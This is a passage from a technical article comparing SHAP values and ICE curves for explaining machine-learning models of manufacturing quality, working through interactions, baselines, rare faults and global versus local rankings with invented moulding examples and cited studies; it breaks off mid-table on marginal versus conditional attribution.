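SHAP measures from the average prediction over the background data, but an engineer usually wants to measure from the target. Fumagalli and colleagues show that in a linear model, an input's effect is its slope times its distance from a baseline value. That baseline is the input's value in the reference product if there is only one, or the input's average if there is a whole background set.

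Suppose each extra degree of melt temperature reduces a part's weight by 0.01 g, the target is 240 °C, and the background is last month's parts, which were made at an average melt temperature of 245 °C. A part made at 245 °C gets a SHAP value of zero for melt temperature, although the melt was five degrees too hot. A part made at 240 °C gets +0.05 g. Both values are correct as comparisons with last month's production, but an engineer looking for departures from the target would draw the wrong conclusion from each.

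The moulding experiment largely avoided this problem because its design is symmetrical. Each setting averages to its middle value, which is its target, so for straight-line effects the background average equals the effect at the target. For curved effects the two can differ. If extra packing time added little weight in the invented example, the effects at levels −1, 0 and +1 might be −0.25, 0 and +0.04 g, which average −0.07 g. A part with its packing time on target would then get a SHAP value of +0.07 g for packing time. If the part's only fault were a packing pressure at level +1, which adds 0.06 g, SHAP would wrongly rank packing time above packing pressure.

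A similar effect may explain why SHAP missed cooling time in the random forest. If cooling time has only a weak effect on weight, a modest bend in a stronger setting's curve would be enough for that setting to outrank it. Interactions could have the same result, because they too can give an on-target setting a nonzero SHAP value.

The published results for the Friedman function also seem to show an effect of the reference. For $x_3$, which enters through the term $20(x_3 - 0.5)^2$, Palar and colleagues report an average SHAP size of 1.707, larger than its ICE spread of 1.509. That would be impossible if SHAP were measured from the average, because a mean absolute deviation can't exceed the standard deviation. Measuring from the term's value at the middle of the $x_3$ range would give about 1.67. Measuring from the true average would give about 1.28, barely above the 1.25 for $x_5$. The choice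 of reference therefore determines whether $x_3$ looks clearly more important than $x_5$ or practically tied with it.

An engineer who knows the target settings can measure SHAP values from them by using one on-target product as the background. The SHAP values for another product then add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that product and its prediction for the on-target one. Every explanation will depend on the on-target prediction, so the target should be a combination of settings that the machine has run and that the model predicts well.

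## How do interactions lead the two methods to different causes?

ICE spread can disagree with SHAP in an additive model because it ignores the product's own value of the input. To find out what interactions do, we need a reading of the ICE curve that matches SHAP whenever there are no interactions. One such reading takes the curve's height at the product's actual value and subtracts the curve's average over the background data:

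$$\text{ICE}_j = f(x) - E\left[f(X_j, x_{-j})\right]$$

Here, the ICE effect of input $j$ is the average change in the prediction when that input moves from its value in a randomly chosen background product to its value in the product under study, with the studied product's other inputs held fixed. In an additive model, this effect equals the SHAP value, $g_j(x_j) - E[g_j(X_j)]$, so any disagreement between SHAP values and ICE effects must come from interactions.

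Suppose for now that the inputs are independent.

### Splitting a prediction into main effects and interactions

Functional ANOVA (functional analysis of variance) writes a prediction as a constant, plus a term for each input alone, plus a term for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a term for all of them:

$$f(x) = f_\emptyset + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots + f_{1 \dots d}(x)$$

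The terms for single inputs are called main effects, and the terms for two or more inputs are called interactions. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) trace this use of the decomposition to papers by Sobol' in 1993 and Stone in 1994. They warn against confusing the decomposition with classical ANOVA, which tests whether groups have different means.

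The terms come from the same value function $v(S)$ that SHAP uses, the average prediction when only the inputs in $S$ keep the product's values:

1. The constant is $v(\emptyset)$, the average prediction.
2. The main effect of input $j$ is $v(\{j\}) - v(\emptyset)$.
3. The interaction of inputs $j$ and $k$ is $v(\{j,k\})$ minus the constant and the two main effects.
4. Each larger interaction is $v(S)$ minus the terms for all smaller sets inside $S$.

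In one formula,

$$f_S(x) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(x)$$

Therefore, $v(S)$ is the sum of the terms for $S$ and all its subsets. A model with six machine settings has 64 terms: the constant, six main effects and 57 interactions, many of which may be close to zero.

Compared with the normal part, the part with a hot melt and long packing has main effects of −2 and +4, which are the effects of each fault on its own, and the interaction of −1 found earlier.

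The size of an interaction depends on the background as well as the model. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the example of $f = x_1x_2$ and a manufactured product with both inputs equal to 1. If the reference has both inputs at 0, the whole prediction is an interaction, because changing either input alone leaves the prediction at 0. SHAP gives each input 1/2, while the ICE effect of each is 1. If the reference has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, only $x_2$ changes, so there is no interaction to divide, and both methods give 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$.

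### Pure, partial and full effects

Fumagalli and colleagues use these terms to sort explanation methods by how much of an input's interactions they count. A pure effect counts none of them, a full effect counts all of them, and a partial effect counts a share of each. For a single product, the three effects of input $j$ are

$$\text{pure}_j = v(\{j\}) - v(\emptyset) = f_j(x_j)$$

$$\text{partial}_j = \phi_j = \sum_{S \ni j} \frac{f_S(x)}{|S|}$$

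$$\text{full}_j = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{j\}) = \sum_{S \ni j} f_S(x)$$

where $S \ni j$ means that the sum runs over all sets that contain $j$. The pure effect is the partial dependence minus the average prediction, the partial effect is the SHAP value, and the full effect is the ICE effect.

An input's pure effect, full effect and SHAP value differ in when the input joins the coalition. For the pure effect it joins first, when there are no other inputs to interact with, and for the full effect it joins last, so it completes every interaction it belongs to. SHAP averages over all joining orders. An interaction among the inputs in $S$ enters the prediction only when the last member of $S$ joins, and in a random order each member is equally likely to be last. Each input in $S$ therefore gets $1/|S|$ of the interaction, as Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) proved in *Unifying local and global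 model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures*.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, gave every input an equal share of each interaction it takes part in, then proved that the totals are Shapley values. They chose equal shares because the whole interaction disappears if any one of its inputs is removed. But this equally supports giving each input the whole interaction, as ICE does. SHAP has to divide the interaction because its values must add up to the product's deviation from the average.

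The other two effects don't generally add up to the deviation, because the pure effects leave out the interactions and the full effects count a pairwise interaction twice and a three-way interaction three times.

With two inputs, SHAP is exactly halfway between the other two. For the hot-melt part, the three effects are:

| | Hot melt | Long packing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure effect (partial dependence)** | −2 | +4 | +2 |
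| **Partial effect (SHAP)** | −2.5 | +3.5 | +1 |
| **Full effect (ICE)** | −3 | +3 | 0 |

With three or more inputs, an input's SHAP value can fall outside the range between its pure and full effects. Suppose an input belongs to a pairwise interaction of +2 and a three-way interaction of −2. These cancel in the full effect, which then equals the pure effect. SHAP adds half of the +2 and a third of the −2, so the SHAP value is 1/3 higher than both effects.

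Fumagalli and colleagues point out that a pure or full effect requires only two coalition values, whereas exact SHAP requires all $2^d$ for $d$ settings. An engineer who has computed exact SHAP values for six settings can therefore get the pure and full effects from the same 64 coalition values.

### The gap between ICE and SHAP

Subtracting the partial effect from the full effect gives the gap between the two methods:

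$$\text{ICE}_j - \phi_j = \sum_{S \ni j} f_S(x)\left(1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\right)$$

The main effect drops out because $1 - 1/1 = 0$. A pairwise interaction contributes half its size to the gap, a three-way interaction two thirds, and an interaction of all six settings five sixths. If a setting has no interactions, the gap is zero. The gap can also be zero when a setting does have interactions, because positive and negative ones can cancel. In a model with six settings, each setting belongs to 31 interactions.

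The formula shows that an ICE curve includes all of the other settings' influence on how the chosen setting affects the outcome, while SHAP averages part of that influence away. For the ICE effect, this is close to the opposite of the explanation that Muaz and colleagues gave, in which only SHAP includes the other settings' contributions.

Gevaert and Saeys (2024) generalise this comparison in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*. They show that, under mild conditions, three choices determine any method that scores inputs by removing them: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to decompose that behaviour, and how to weight the resulting terms. SHAP and the ICE effect make the same first two choices and differ only in their weights.

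Fumagalli and colleagues classify ICE slightly differently, as a full effect measured from a single reference point, because each point on an ICE curve compares the product's prediction with the prediction at one alternative value of the input. Averaging that comparison over the background values gives the ICE effect used here. Without this averaging, ICE and SHAP could measure a curved effect from different baselines and disagree even when the inputs don't interact.

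To compare the three effects, Fumagalli and colleagues used a function with known interactions:

$$F(x) = 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

They drew 10,000 samples of four normally distributed inputs, the last of which does nothing, and fitted a linear model that contained exactly the right terms. They then explained the prediction for a product with all four inputs equal to 1, and repeated this 30 times. For uncorrelated inputs, the exact effects are:

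| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| **Partial (SHAP)** | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 0 | 8 |
| **Full (ICE)** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The prediction is 8 above the average, and only the SHAP values add up to 8. The first three inputs have equal pure effects. The other two rows show that $x_1$ and $x_2$ take part in more interactions than $x_3$.

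Fumagalli and colleagues also repeated the test with inputs correlated at 0.9. The product $x_1x_2$ then averages 0.9 instead of 0, so part of the three-way interaction becomes a main effect of $x_3$. This raises the pure effect of $x_3$ to 2.9. The full effects stay at 4, 4 and 3 as long as absent inputs are filled in independently of the inputs kept. The fitted models contained the right terms from the start, so the test illustrates the formulas but gives little evidence about what a random forest or neural network would learn.

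### A different input ranks first

An interaction can change which input comes first. Take an invented model of a part's deviation from its target weight, in hundredths of a gram:

$$f(x) = x_1 + 1.6\,x_2x_3$$

Here $x_1$ is packing pressure, $x_2$ is melt temperature and $x_3$ is packing time. Each is measured in steps from its target, which is also its background average. One part was made with all three settings one step above target, so its predicted deviation is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6.

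Melt temperature and packing time have no main effects. A hotter melt makes the part heavier when packing is long and lighter when it is short, and these effects cancel when averaged over the background data. The model's only interaction is between these two settings, which share its effect of 1.6.

| | Packing pressure | Melt temperature | Packing time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SHAP** | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
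| **ICE effect** | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

SHAP ranks packing pressure first, and ICE ranks it last. If an engineer follows SHAP and resets the pressure, the model predicts a remaining deviation of 1.6. Following ICE, the engineer would reset either the melt temperature or the packing time, and the predicted deviation would be 1.0. ICE is therefore the better guide if only one setting can change. Because the model is linear in each setting, the ICE effect is exactly how much resetting that setting to its target would reduce the prediction.

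When an engineer resets two settings, SHAP's ranking is the better guide. It leads to packing pressure plus either melt temperature or packing time, which brings the deviation to zero. Melt temperature and packing time have the largest ICE effects, but resetting both still leaves the part 1.0 too heavy, because the first change already removes their interaction. The ICE effects sum to 4.2, although the part is only 2.6 too heavy, so an engineer can't add them up to predict the combined effect of several changes.

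The ranking reverses because ICE compares the main effect of 1 with the whole interaction, while SHAP compares it with half the interaction. The reversal occurs only if the interaction is between one and two times the size of the main effect. If the interaction involved $k$ inputs, SHAP would give each input $1/k$ of it, and the range would widen to between one and $k$ times the main effect.

If the model has only two inputs, their interaction changes both effects by the same amount within each method, so the signed difference between the effects is the same under SHAP and ICE. The ranking by size can still change if the effects have opposite signs. For the hot-melt part, the two effects were tied in size under ICE. If the interaction had been −1.5 instead of −1, SHAP would have given −2.75 to the hot melt and +3.25 to long packing, while ICE would have given −3.5 and +2.5. SHAP would then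 have ranked long packing first, and ICE would have ranked the hot melt first.

### The same input gets opposite signs

The methods can also disagree about whether a setting made the part heavier or lighter. In a second invented model,

$$f(x) = x_1 + 1.5\,x_1x_2$$

where $x_1$ is packing time and $x_2$ is melt temperature, again in steps from target with an average of zero. One part had packing a step too long and the melt a step too cold, so $x = (1, -1)$. Its predicted deviation is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, meaning that it is slightly too light.

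| | Packing time | Melt temperature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure effect** | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| **SHAP** | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| **ICE effect** | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

According to SHAP, the long packing time made this part heavier, but according to ICE it made the part lighter. In this model, a longer packing time adds weight at the normal melt temperature, but in a melt this cold each extra step changes the weight by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. SHAP averages over both situations.

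An engineer who follows SHAP would reset the melt and leave the packing time unchanged, since the packing time seems to be pushing the weight in the right direction. The model predicts that the part would then be 1.0 too heavy, twice the original error. Lengthening the packing further to add weight would make the part 1.0 too light. Resetting only the packing time would bring the deviation to zero.

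An engineer can find this solution by choosing the setting whose ICE effect matches the deviation. The part is off by −0.5, and packing time has an ICE effect of −0.5. Melt temperature has a larger ICE effect, so an engineer who picked the largest effect would reset melt temperature and overshoot in the same way.

With two inputs, SHAP gives $m + i/2$ and ICE gives $m + i$, where $m$ is the main effect and $i$ is the interaction. These values have opposite signs when the interaction opposes the main effect and is between one and two times its size. If the interaction is smaller than the main effect, both values have the same sign as the main effect, and if it is more than twice as large, both have the opposite sign.

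A feature's SHAP value is zero when its interaction with another feature is exactly twice the size of its main effect and has the opposite sign. Hiabu and colleagues give an example using the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, with standardised inputs that have a correlation of 0.3. For a product with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the main effect of $x_1$ is +0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero. An engineer would conclude that $x_1$ had nothing to do with the outcome. The ICE effect of $x_1$ is −0.4, because it includes the full interaction of −0.8.

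Hiabu and colleagues argue that a local explanation should therefore report interactions separately instead of combining them into one number per input. This would have exposed the problem in both examples. But the number of terms doubles with each extra input, so they consider it practical only when the model is built from parts that each use a few inputs, such as shallow decision trees. They provide software for gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees.

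Fumagalli and colleagues found a sign reversal in a language model that scores how positive a film review is. For the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the pure effect of "but" was negative, while its SHAP value and full effect were both positive. The word's interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable" outweighed its pure effect, even after SHAP divided them among the words involved.

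### A defect that needs both faults

Some defects appear only when two faults occur together. Suppose a part warps if the mould was too hot and the cooling time was too short, but not if only one of these happened. The model predicts 1 for a warped part and 0 for a good one. In the background data, each fault occurs independently in a proportion $p$ of products. The part to be explained has both faults.

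The average prediction is $p^2$, the chance that a background product has both faults. If one fault is kept and the other input is filled in from the background, the average is $p$. With both faults kept, it is 1. These values give

$$\text{main effect} = p - p^2, \qquad \text{interaction} = 1 - 2p + p^2 = (1-p)^2$$

Each fault therefore has an ICE effect of $1 - p$ and a SHAP value of

$$\phi = p(1-p) + \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} = \frac{1-p^2}{2}$$

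If each fault occurs in one product in ten, each has an ICE effect of 0.9 and a SHAP value of 0.495. The ICE curve drops from 1 to 0 when either fault is corrected. The ICE effect is below 1 only because some background products have the same fault.

An engineer who follows ICE would see that correcting either fault is enough for the model to predict a good part, and would correct whichever is cheaper to fix. SHAP splits the credit almost equally between the two faults. An engineer who reads each SHAP value as the share of the problem that one repair would solve might expect correcting the mould temperature to halve the risk, and would correct both faults. The second repair is unnecessary for this part because the model already predicts a good part after the first.

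The second repair may still be worthwhile for the process, because if the cooling time stays too short, the parts will warp again the next time the mould overheats. Neither method measures this benefit, since both explain a single prediction.

### A defect that either fault can cause

The most serious problem for ICE arises when two faults are each enough to cause the defect. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used this case to argue for Shapley values. In their example, the expression "1 OR 1", hiding either value leaves the result at 1 because the other value is still 1. A method that removes one input at a time therefore assigns no importance to either value, although together they determine the result.

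In moulding, a part might come out incomplete if the melt was too cold or the injection too slow, and this part had both faults. The average prediction is $1 - (1-p)^2$, the chance that a background product has at least one fault. Keeping either fault is enough to bring the prediction to 1, so

$$\text{main effect} = (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{interaction} = -(1-p)^2$$

The two cancel completely in the ICE effect, which is zero for both faults. Both ICE curves are flat, so their ICE spread is zero as well. SHAP subtracts only half of the interaction and gives each fault

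$$\phi = (1-p)^2 - \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2}$$

Štrumbelj and Kononenko assumed that each value was equally likely to be 0 or 1. With $p = 1/2$, the formula gives their result of 1/8 for each input.

An engineer who follows ICE would conclude that neither fault matters and look for the cause among the other settings. Adjusting those does not change the model's prediction of an incomplete part. An engineer who follows SHAP would find both faults. Correcting both brings the prediction to 0, but correcting only the first leaves it at 1, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that SHAP had named a harmless setting.

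Štrumbelj and Kononenko call the finding that both values are irrelevant an incorrect explanation. It is incorrect as an explanation of why the part is incomplete, but the flat curves correctly show that no single repair will help. The SHAP values don't show this.

SHAP can hardly distinguish this case from the previous one when faults are rare. The table gives the values for each of the two faults.

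| Background fault rate $p$ | Both faults needed: SHAP | Both faults needed: ICE | Either fault enough: SHAP | Either fault enough: ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **0.1** | 0.495 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0 |
| **0.5** | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

Each fault has a SHAP value of exactly one half in both cases when measured against fault-free products, even though one part needs a single repair and the other needs two. The ICE effects differ between the cases, at 1 and 0 respectively. But an ICE effect of 0 can mean either that the input is irrelevant or that another fault is masking it. SHAP distinguishes these possibilities, so an engineer needs both numbers for these two defects.

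The interaction alone wouldn't be enough either, as Oh (2026) shows in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*. With $p = 1/2$, the interaction is −0.25 when either fault is enough to cause a defect and both are present, so the part is defective and needs two repairs. It is also −0.25 when both faults are needed and only one is present, so the part is fine. Oh distinguishes the two cases by also checking how much of the prediction the remaining inputs produce without the input in question.

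These calculations are easier when each fault is either present or absent, because each input then has only two values to average over. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) covers models whose inputs are all categorical, and also obtains Shapley values by dividing each term equally among its inputs.

### How different are the answers for real models?

The invented models show what can happen, but their interactions were chosen to make the two methods disagree. Oh measured the same quantities in models fitted to real data, though none of the data came from manufacturing. Oh calls the pure effect the "standalone effect" and the ICE effect the "in-context effect."

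Oh compared the rankings of inputs by ICE effect and by SHAP value on six datasets, including house prices, bicycle rentals and bank marketing, with six types of model for each. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.42 to 0.84. Ignoring ties, the two methods therefore put between 71% and 92% of pairs of inputs in the same order.

These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement that matters to someone looking for a cause. Each combination of dataset and model contributed only ten predictions, and both methods relied on random samples, so inputs with tiny effects could easily swap ranks by chance. The methods agreed more on the top inputs. In random forests for wine quality and medical insurance charges, with 50 predictions each, they typically shared two or three of their top three inputs.

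In the insurance model, smoking had by far the largest effect on predicted charges, and it interacted with body-mass index (BMI). For seven smokers with a BMI of 30 or more, the interactions raised the effect of smoking by an average of $7,198. For smokers with a lower BMI, they reduced it by an average of $8,804. If these amounts come mostly from pairwise interactions, ICE would give smoking an effect about $3,600 higher than SHAP would in the first group and about $4,400 lower in the second.

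Two inputs with the same SHAP value can therefore have very different ICE effects. In two of the wines, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175. Its interactions contributed 0.008 in the first wine and 0.078 in the second, so alcohol acted almost independently of the other measurements in the first wine but depended on them in the second.

In another analysis, Oh sorted inputs into types, such as those that act alone, those that other inputs amplify and those that other inputs make redundant. Across four datasets, 45% to 57% of pairs of inputs with nearly equal SHAP values had different types. The types depend on cut-offs, so some of these pairs may differ only slightly. The analysis left out inputs with negligible effects or uncertain types, which removed about three quarters of the cases.

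Finally, Oh tested which ranking better identified the inputs a prediction depends on. Oh replaced the top-ranked inputs with background values and measured how far the prediction moved, averaged over different numbers of replaced inputs.

| Ranking | Wine: drop in predicted probability | Insurance: change in predicted charges |
|---|---|---|
| **ICE effect** | 0.146 | $8,113 |
| **SHAP** | 0.155 | $8,027 |
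| **Random order** | 0.097 | $5,075 |

SHAP did slightly better on wine and ICE slightly better on insurance, but the differences were too small to favour either method. Both did far better than a random order.

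## Why can a summary over many products name a different cause from one product's explanation?

An engineer can get a different answer without switching between SHAP and ICE, just by moving from one product's explanation to an average over many products. Braham, Ruddock and Hardin (2025), in *Generating and leveraging explanations of AI/ML models in materials and manufacturing research*, sort the common methods by how many products and how many inputs they cover:

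| | One product | Many products |
|---|---|---|
| **All inputs** | SHAP values | Mean absolute SHAP values |
| **One input** | ICE curve | Partial dependence plot, SHAP dependence plot |

The mean absolute SHAP value is the usual way to rank inputs globally. It averages the size of an input's SHAP value over $N$ products:

$$\bar{\phi}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\phi_j(x_i)|$$

The absolute value is necessary because positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. If the inputs are independent, each input's SHAP values average zero over the background data. But taking absolute values also removes the direction of the effect. *φ-Table* (2025) points out that an input can rank high without a stable positive or negative direction. It therefore uses SHAP only to choose inputs and determines the direction in a separate statistical step.

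A SHAP dependence plot keeps the sign of each SHAP value. It has one dot per product, with the input's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) includes such plots for a model of mortality risk fitted to 14,407 people. The dots for people with a systolic blood pressure of 180 were at different heights because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people. Vertical scatter like this indicates interactions between inputs.

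Replacing the dots with a line through their averages removes the scatter. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) draw this line in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* by averaging the SHAP values in 20 bins along the input's range. With independent inputs and enough data, the interactions average out at every value of the input, so the line matches the partial dependence plot shifted to average zero. Both lines then show only the pure effect.

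### Opposite effects that cancel

Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations from the function that Palar and colleagues later reused,

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbf{1}[X_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise}$$

where the bracket equals 1 if $X_3$ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, and each input is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Goldstein and colleagues fitted boosted trees to the data and plotted the partial dependence on $X_2$. The plot was nearly flat, which suggests that $X_2$ hardly matters. But the ICE curves were steep lines, some rising and some falling.

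In the formula, the slopes of +5 and −5 each apply to half the data, so they average to zero. The partial dependence on $X_3$ is also flat, because its effect reverses with the sign of $X_2$. Only $X_1$, by far the weakest input, has a partial dependence plot with a slope.

The table compares the summaries for the formula without noise. The last two rows are for a single product with $X_1 = 0.5$, $X_2 = 0.8$ and $X_3 = 0.5$.

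| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rise in partial dependence from −1 to 1** | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean absolute SHAP value** | 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| **SHAP value, one product** | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| **ICE effect, one product** | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |

An engineer who used partial dependence to pick likely causes would choose $X_1$ and ignore the two inputs behind nearly all of the variation. The mean absolute SHAP value ranks the inputs correctly here, but it doesn't show that raising $X_2$ helps some products and harms others. In a SHAP dependence plot, these opposite effects would appear as two crossing lines of dots, with slopes of 2.5 and −2.5, though a line through the averages of the dots would be flat.

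Selbæk and Hammer show how to measure the loss. They prove that when inputs are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive approximation of a model, so the variance it misses comes entirely from interactions. For this function, the sum captures about 0.2% of the variance.

A similar cancellation appeared in real data from a clinical trial of depression treatments. Goldstein and colleagues modelled the symptom scores of 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence plot showed no difference between the treatments, but switching an individual patient from one to the other changed the predicted score by −3 to +3 points, depending on the patient. That span is almost 20% of the observed range. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

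They also checked whether such a pattern could arise by chance. They hid the real ICE plot among 19 plots from models fitted to simulated data in which the treatment had no interactions. The real plot stood out, which is evidence of an interaction at the 5% significance level. When they did the same for pH in their white-wine model, the real plot was much harder to pick out, so the evidence for that interaction was modest.

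In a factory, products from different machines can also form subgroups. *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Critical Process Parameters Influencing Product Quality Defects* (2026) compared the causes of defects on two core-making machines. Sand temperature was the most influential input across both models, but the causes varied enough for the study to recommend a separate quality strategy for each machine. A single ranking for both machines would have hidden those differences, which is one reason to use regional explanations, computed separately for groups of similar products.

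### An alloy that departs from the average

Braham and colleagues found two conflicts between local and global explanations of a model that predicts the hardness of metal alloys. Its inputs are the fraction of each element and the crystal phases present. They examined one alloy with a predicted Vickers hardness of 552.6, compared with an average prediction of 462.5.

| | Across the dataset | For this alloy |
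|---|---|---|
| **Titanium** | Average SHAP value falls as the titanium fraction rises | ICE curve rises to a plateau, and the SHAP value is strongly positive |
| **Nickel** | High mean absolute SHAP value | Small negative SHAP value |

For titanium, SHAP and ICE agree about the alloy itself, but both local explanations differ from the average over the dataset. Braham and colleagues suggest that the alloy "probably" belongs to a subset of the data that behaves differently from the majority. As evidence, they cite the wide spread of SHAP values around the average, which means that rising curves like this one may not be unusual. They recommend clustering or histograms to investigate further but used neither, so the subset is unconfirmed.

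The guess is plausible because the model has interactions between inputs. When the inputs were added one at a time, iron contributed +8.3 to the alloy's hardness in one order and −34.7 in the reverse order. If the model were additive, iron's contribution would be the same in both orders when absent inputs are filled in from the background data.

The average SHAP curve and the ICE curve may also disagree because the fractions of the elements in an alloy must sum to 1, so alloys with more titanium have less of something else. The SHAP curve compares real alloys, which also differ in those other elements, while the ICE curve raises titanium alone and passes through compositions that can't exist.

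A partial dependence plot for titanium would help separate the two explanations. If the plot fell, most of the dataset would behave differently from this alloy, as Braham and colleagues suspect. If it rose, the alloy's curve would be typical, and the falling SHAP average would have to come from both interactions and dependence between the elements. If either were absent, the averaged SHAP curve and the partial dependence plot would have the same shape.

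This alloy's nickel fraction is 0.256, which Braham and colleagues say is likely to be near the mean, so nickel moves the prediction very little from the average. Nickel can still matter a great deal in alloys with much more or much less of it. Similarly, a moulding machine's most influential setting can be on target in a faulty part. However, Braham and colleagues don't report the mean nickel fraction, and a small SHAP value can also result from a main effect and interactions that cancel. An ICE curve for nickel would show whether changing it affects this alloy's predicted hardness.

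### How a rare fault drops out of the ranking

A factory may record hundreds of inputs, too many to study one by one, so analysts commonly rank them by a global SHAP score, keep the top few as possible causes, and examine those more closely, for instance with ICE curves for a bad part. *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) kept the inputs that together made up 70% of the total SHAP importance. *CLAIRE* (2026), a study of fault detection in manufacturing, used SHAP rankings to identify what it calls the "true root causes of faults", then drew a SHAP dependence plot for one of the top inputs.

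The first step can discard the cause of a rare fault. In an invented example, three inputs affect a part's weight independently, and their effects add up. Packing pressure makes half the parts 0.03 g too heavy and the other half 0.03 g too light. Cooling time does the same, but by 0.02 g. Melt temperature is normal for 99% of parts. For the other 1%, the melt is far too hot, which makes each part 0.50 g lighter.

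The average effect of melt temperature is −0.005 g. An overheated part therefore gets a SHAP value of −0.495 g for it, and every other part gets +0.005 g. The mean absolute value is

$$0.01 \times 0.495 + 0.99 \times 0.005 = 0.0099 \text{ g}$$

| | Packing pressure | Cooling time | Melt temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean absolute SHAP value** | 0.030 g | 0.020 g | 0.0099 g |
| **Share of the total** | 50% | 33% | 17% |
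| **Largest absolute SHAP value** | 0.030 g | 0.020 g | 0.495 g |
| **Root mean square SHAP value** | 0.030 g | 0.020 g | 0.050 g |

Melt temperature ranks last in the summary, although in an overheated part its SHAP value is more than 16 times that of packing pressure. With a cut-off at 70% of the total, an engineer would keep packing pressure and cooling time and drop melt temperature. ICE curves would then show that changing packing pressure could shift the weight by at most 0.06 g, and changing cooling time by at most 0.04 g, which is far too little to explain a part that is half a gram too light.

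For an effect of size $\Delta$ that occurs in a proportion $p$ of parts, the mean absolute SHAP value in this additive model is $2p(1-p)\Delta$. Overheating would have to change the weight by more than 1 g before melt temperature ranked above even cooling time. Squaring the SHAP values before averaging gives large effects more weight and would rank melt temperature first here, but melt temperature would come last again if only one part in a thousand overheated.

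The faulty part's own SHAP values would show the problem. They must add up to the difference between the part's prediction and the average prediction, and packing pressure and cooling time together account for at most 0.05 g of that difference.

Lundberg and colleagues proposed the SHAP summary plot to address this weakness of averages. For each input, it shows a dot for every product's SHAP value instead of a single bar. In their mortality model, many medical test results had long tails of dots far to the right. These inputs had little importance on average but greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people.

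In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Quality Engineering in Manufacturing* (2019), Ziekow, Schreier and colleagues proposed scores that pick out such inputs automatically. One score is the largest SHAP value an input reaches in the direction of a fault. They tested it on 10,000 simulated products with two measurements, A and B, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance of failing was about 20% for products with A below 0.8 and about 98% for products with B above 0.99.

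| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **Average SHAP score** | 0.866 | 0.030 |
| **Largest SHAP value towards a fault** | 0.706 | 7.591 |

The better ranking depends on the engineer's aim. Ziekow and colleagues wanted simple rules for removing bad products early. Rejecting everything with A below 0.8 would discard 80% of production, and most of those products would be good. Rejecting products with B above 0.99 would remove about 100, nearly all of them bad. But an engineer who wants to reduce total failures should start with A, which is involved in about 1,600 of them.

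Ziekow and colleagues also tried the scores on about a year of production data from the German manufacturer SICK AG, with roughly 100 test measurements as inputs. One measurement was missing from the top ten by average SHAP value but came first by largest SHAP value. Products for which this measurement fell outside its normal range had a very high failure rate. There were few such failures, though, and a score based on a single extreme value is sensitive to outliers, so they suggest a high quantile might be safer than the maximum. The top input by average SHAP value was the product's identification number, which works roughly like a counter. It can't cause a fault, but its high rank suggested problems during certain periods of production.

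An input can matter even if its average SHAP value is exactly zero. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function of two inputs whose data points all lie on a ring. The function depends on the first input, yet that input's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. This is possible because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values off the ring, and the function's values there cancel the effect.

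Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values, so that the average includes combinations of values that never occurred together. They prove that an input with a small average on the shuffled data has little impact on the predictions and can be discarded. But in the rare-fault example, shuffling would leave melt temperature's score at about 0.0099 g, because the inputs there are already independent.

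## What is the difference between marginal and conditional attribution?

Marginal attribution, the usual version of SHAP, fills in absent inputs with values from the background data, regardless of the values of the inputs it keeps. Conditional attribution fills them in with values that are likely given the inputs it keeps. The two versions agree if the inputs are independent, but inputs on a production line often aren't. For example, operators may lengthen the cooling time whenever the melt runs hot, and several sensors may respond to the same change in temperature. The two versions can then rank different inputs first for the same part, and only the marginal version works like ICE.

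### The words "marginal" and "conditional"

Both words have several meanings in this field.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
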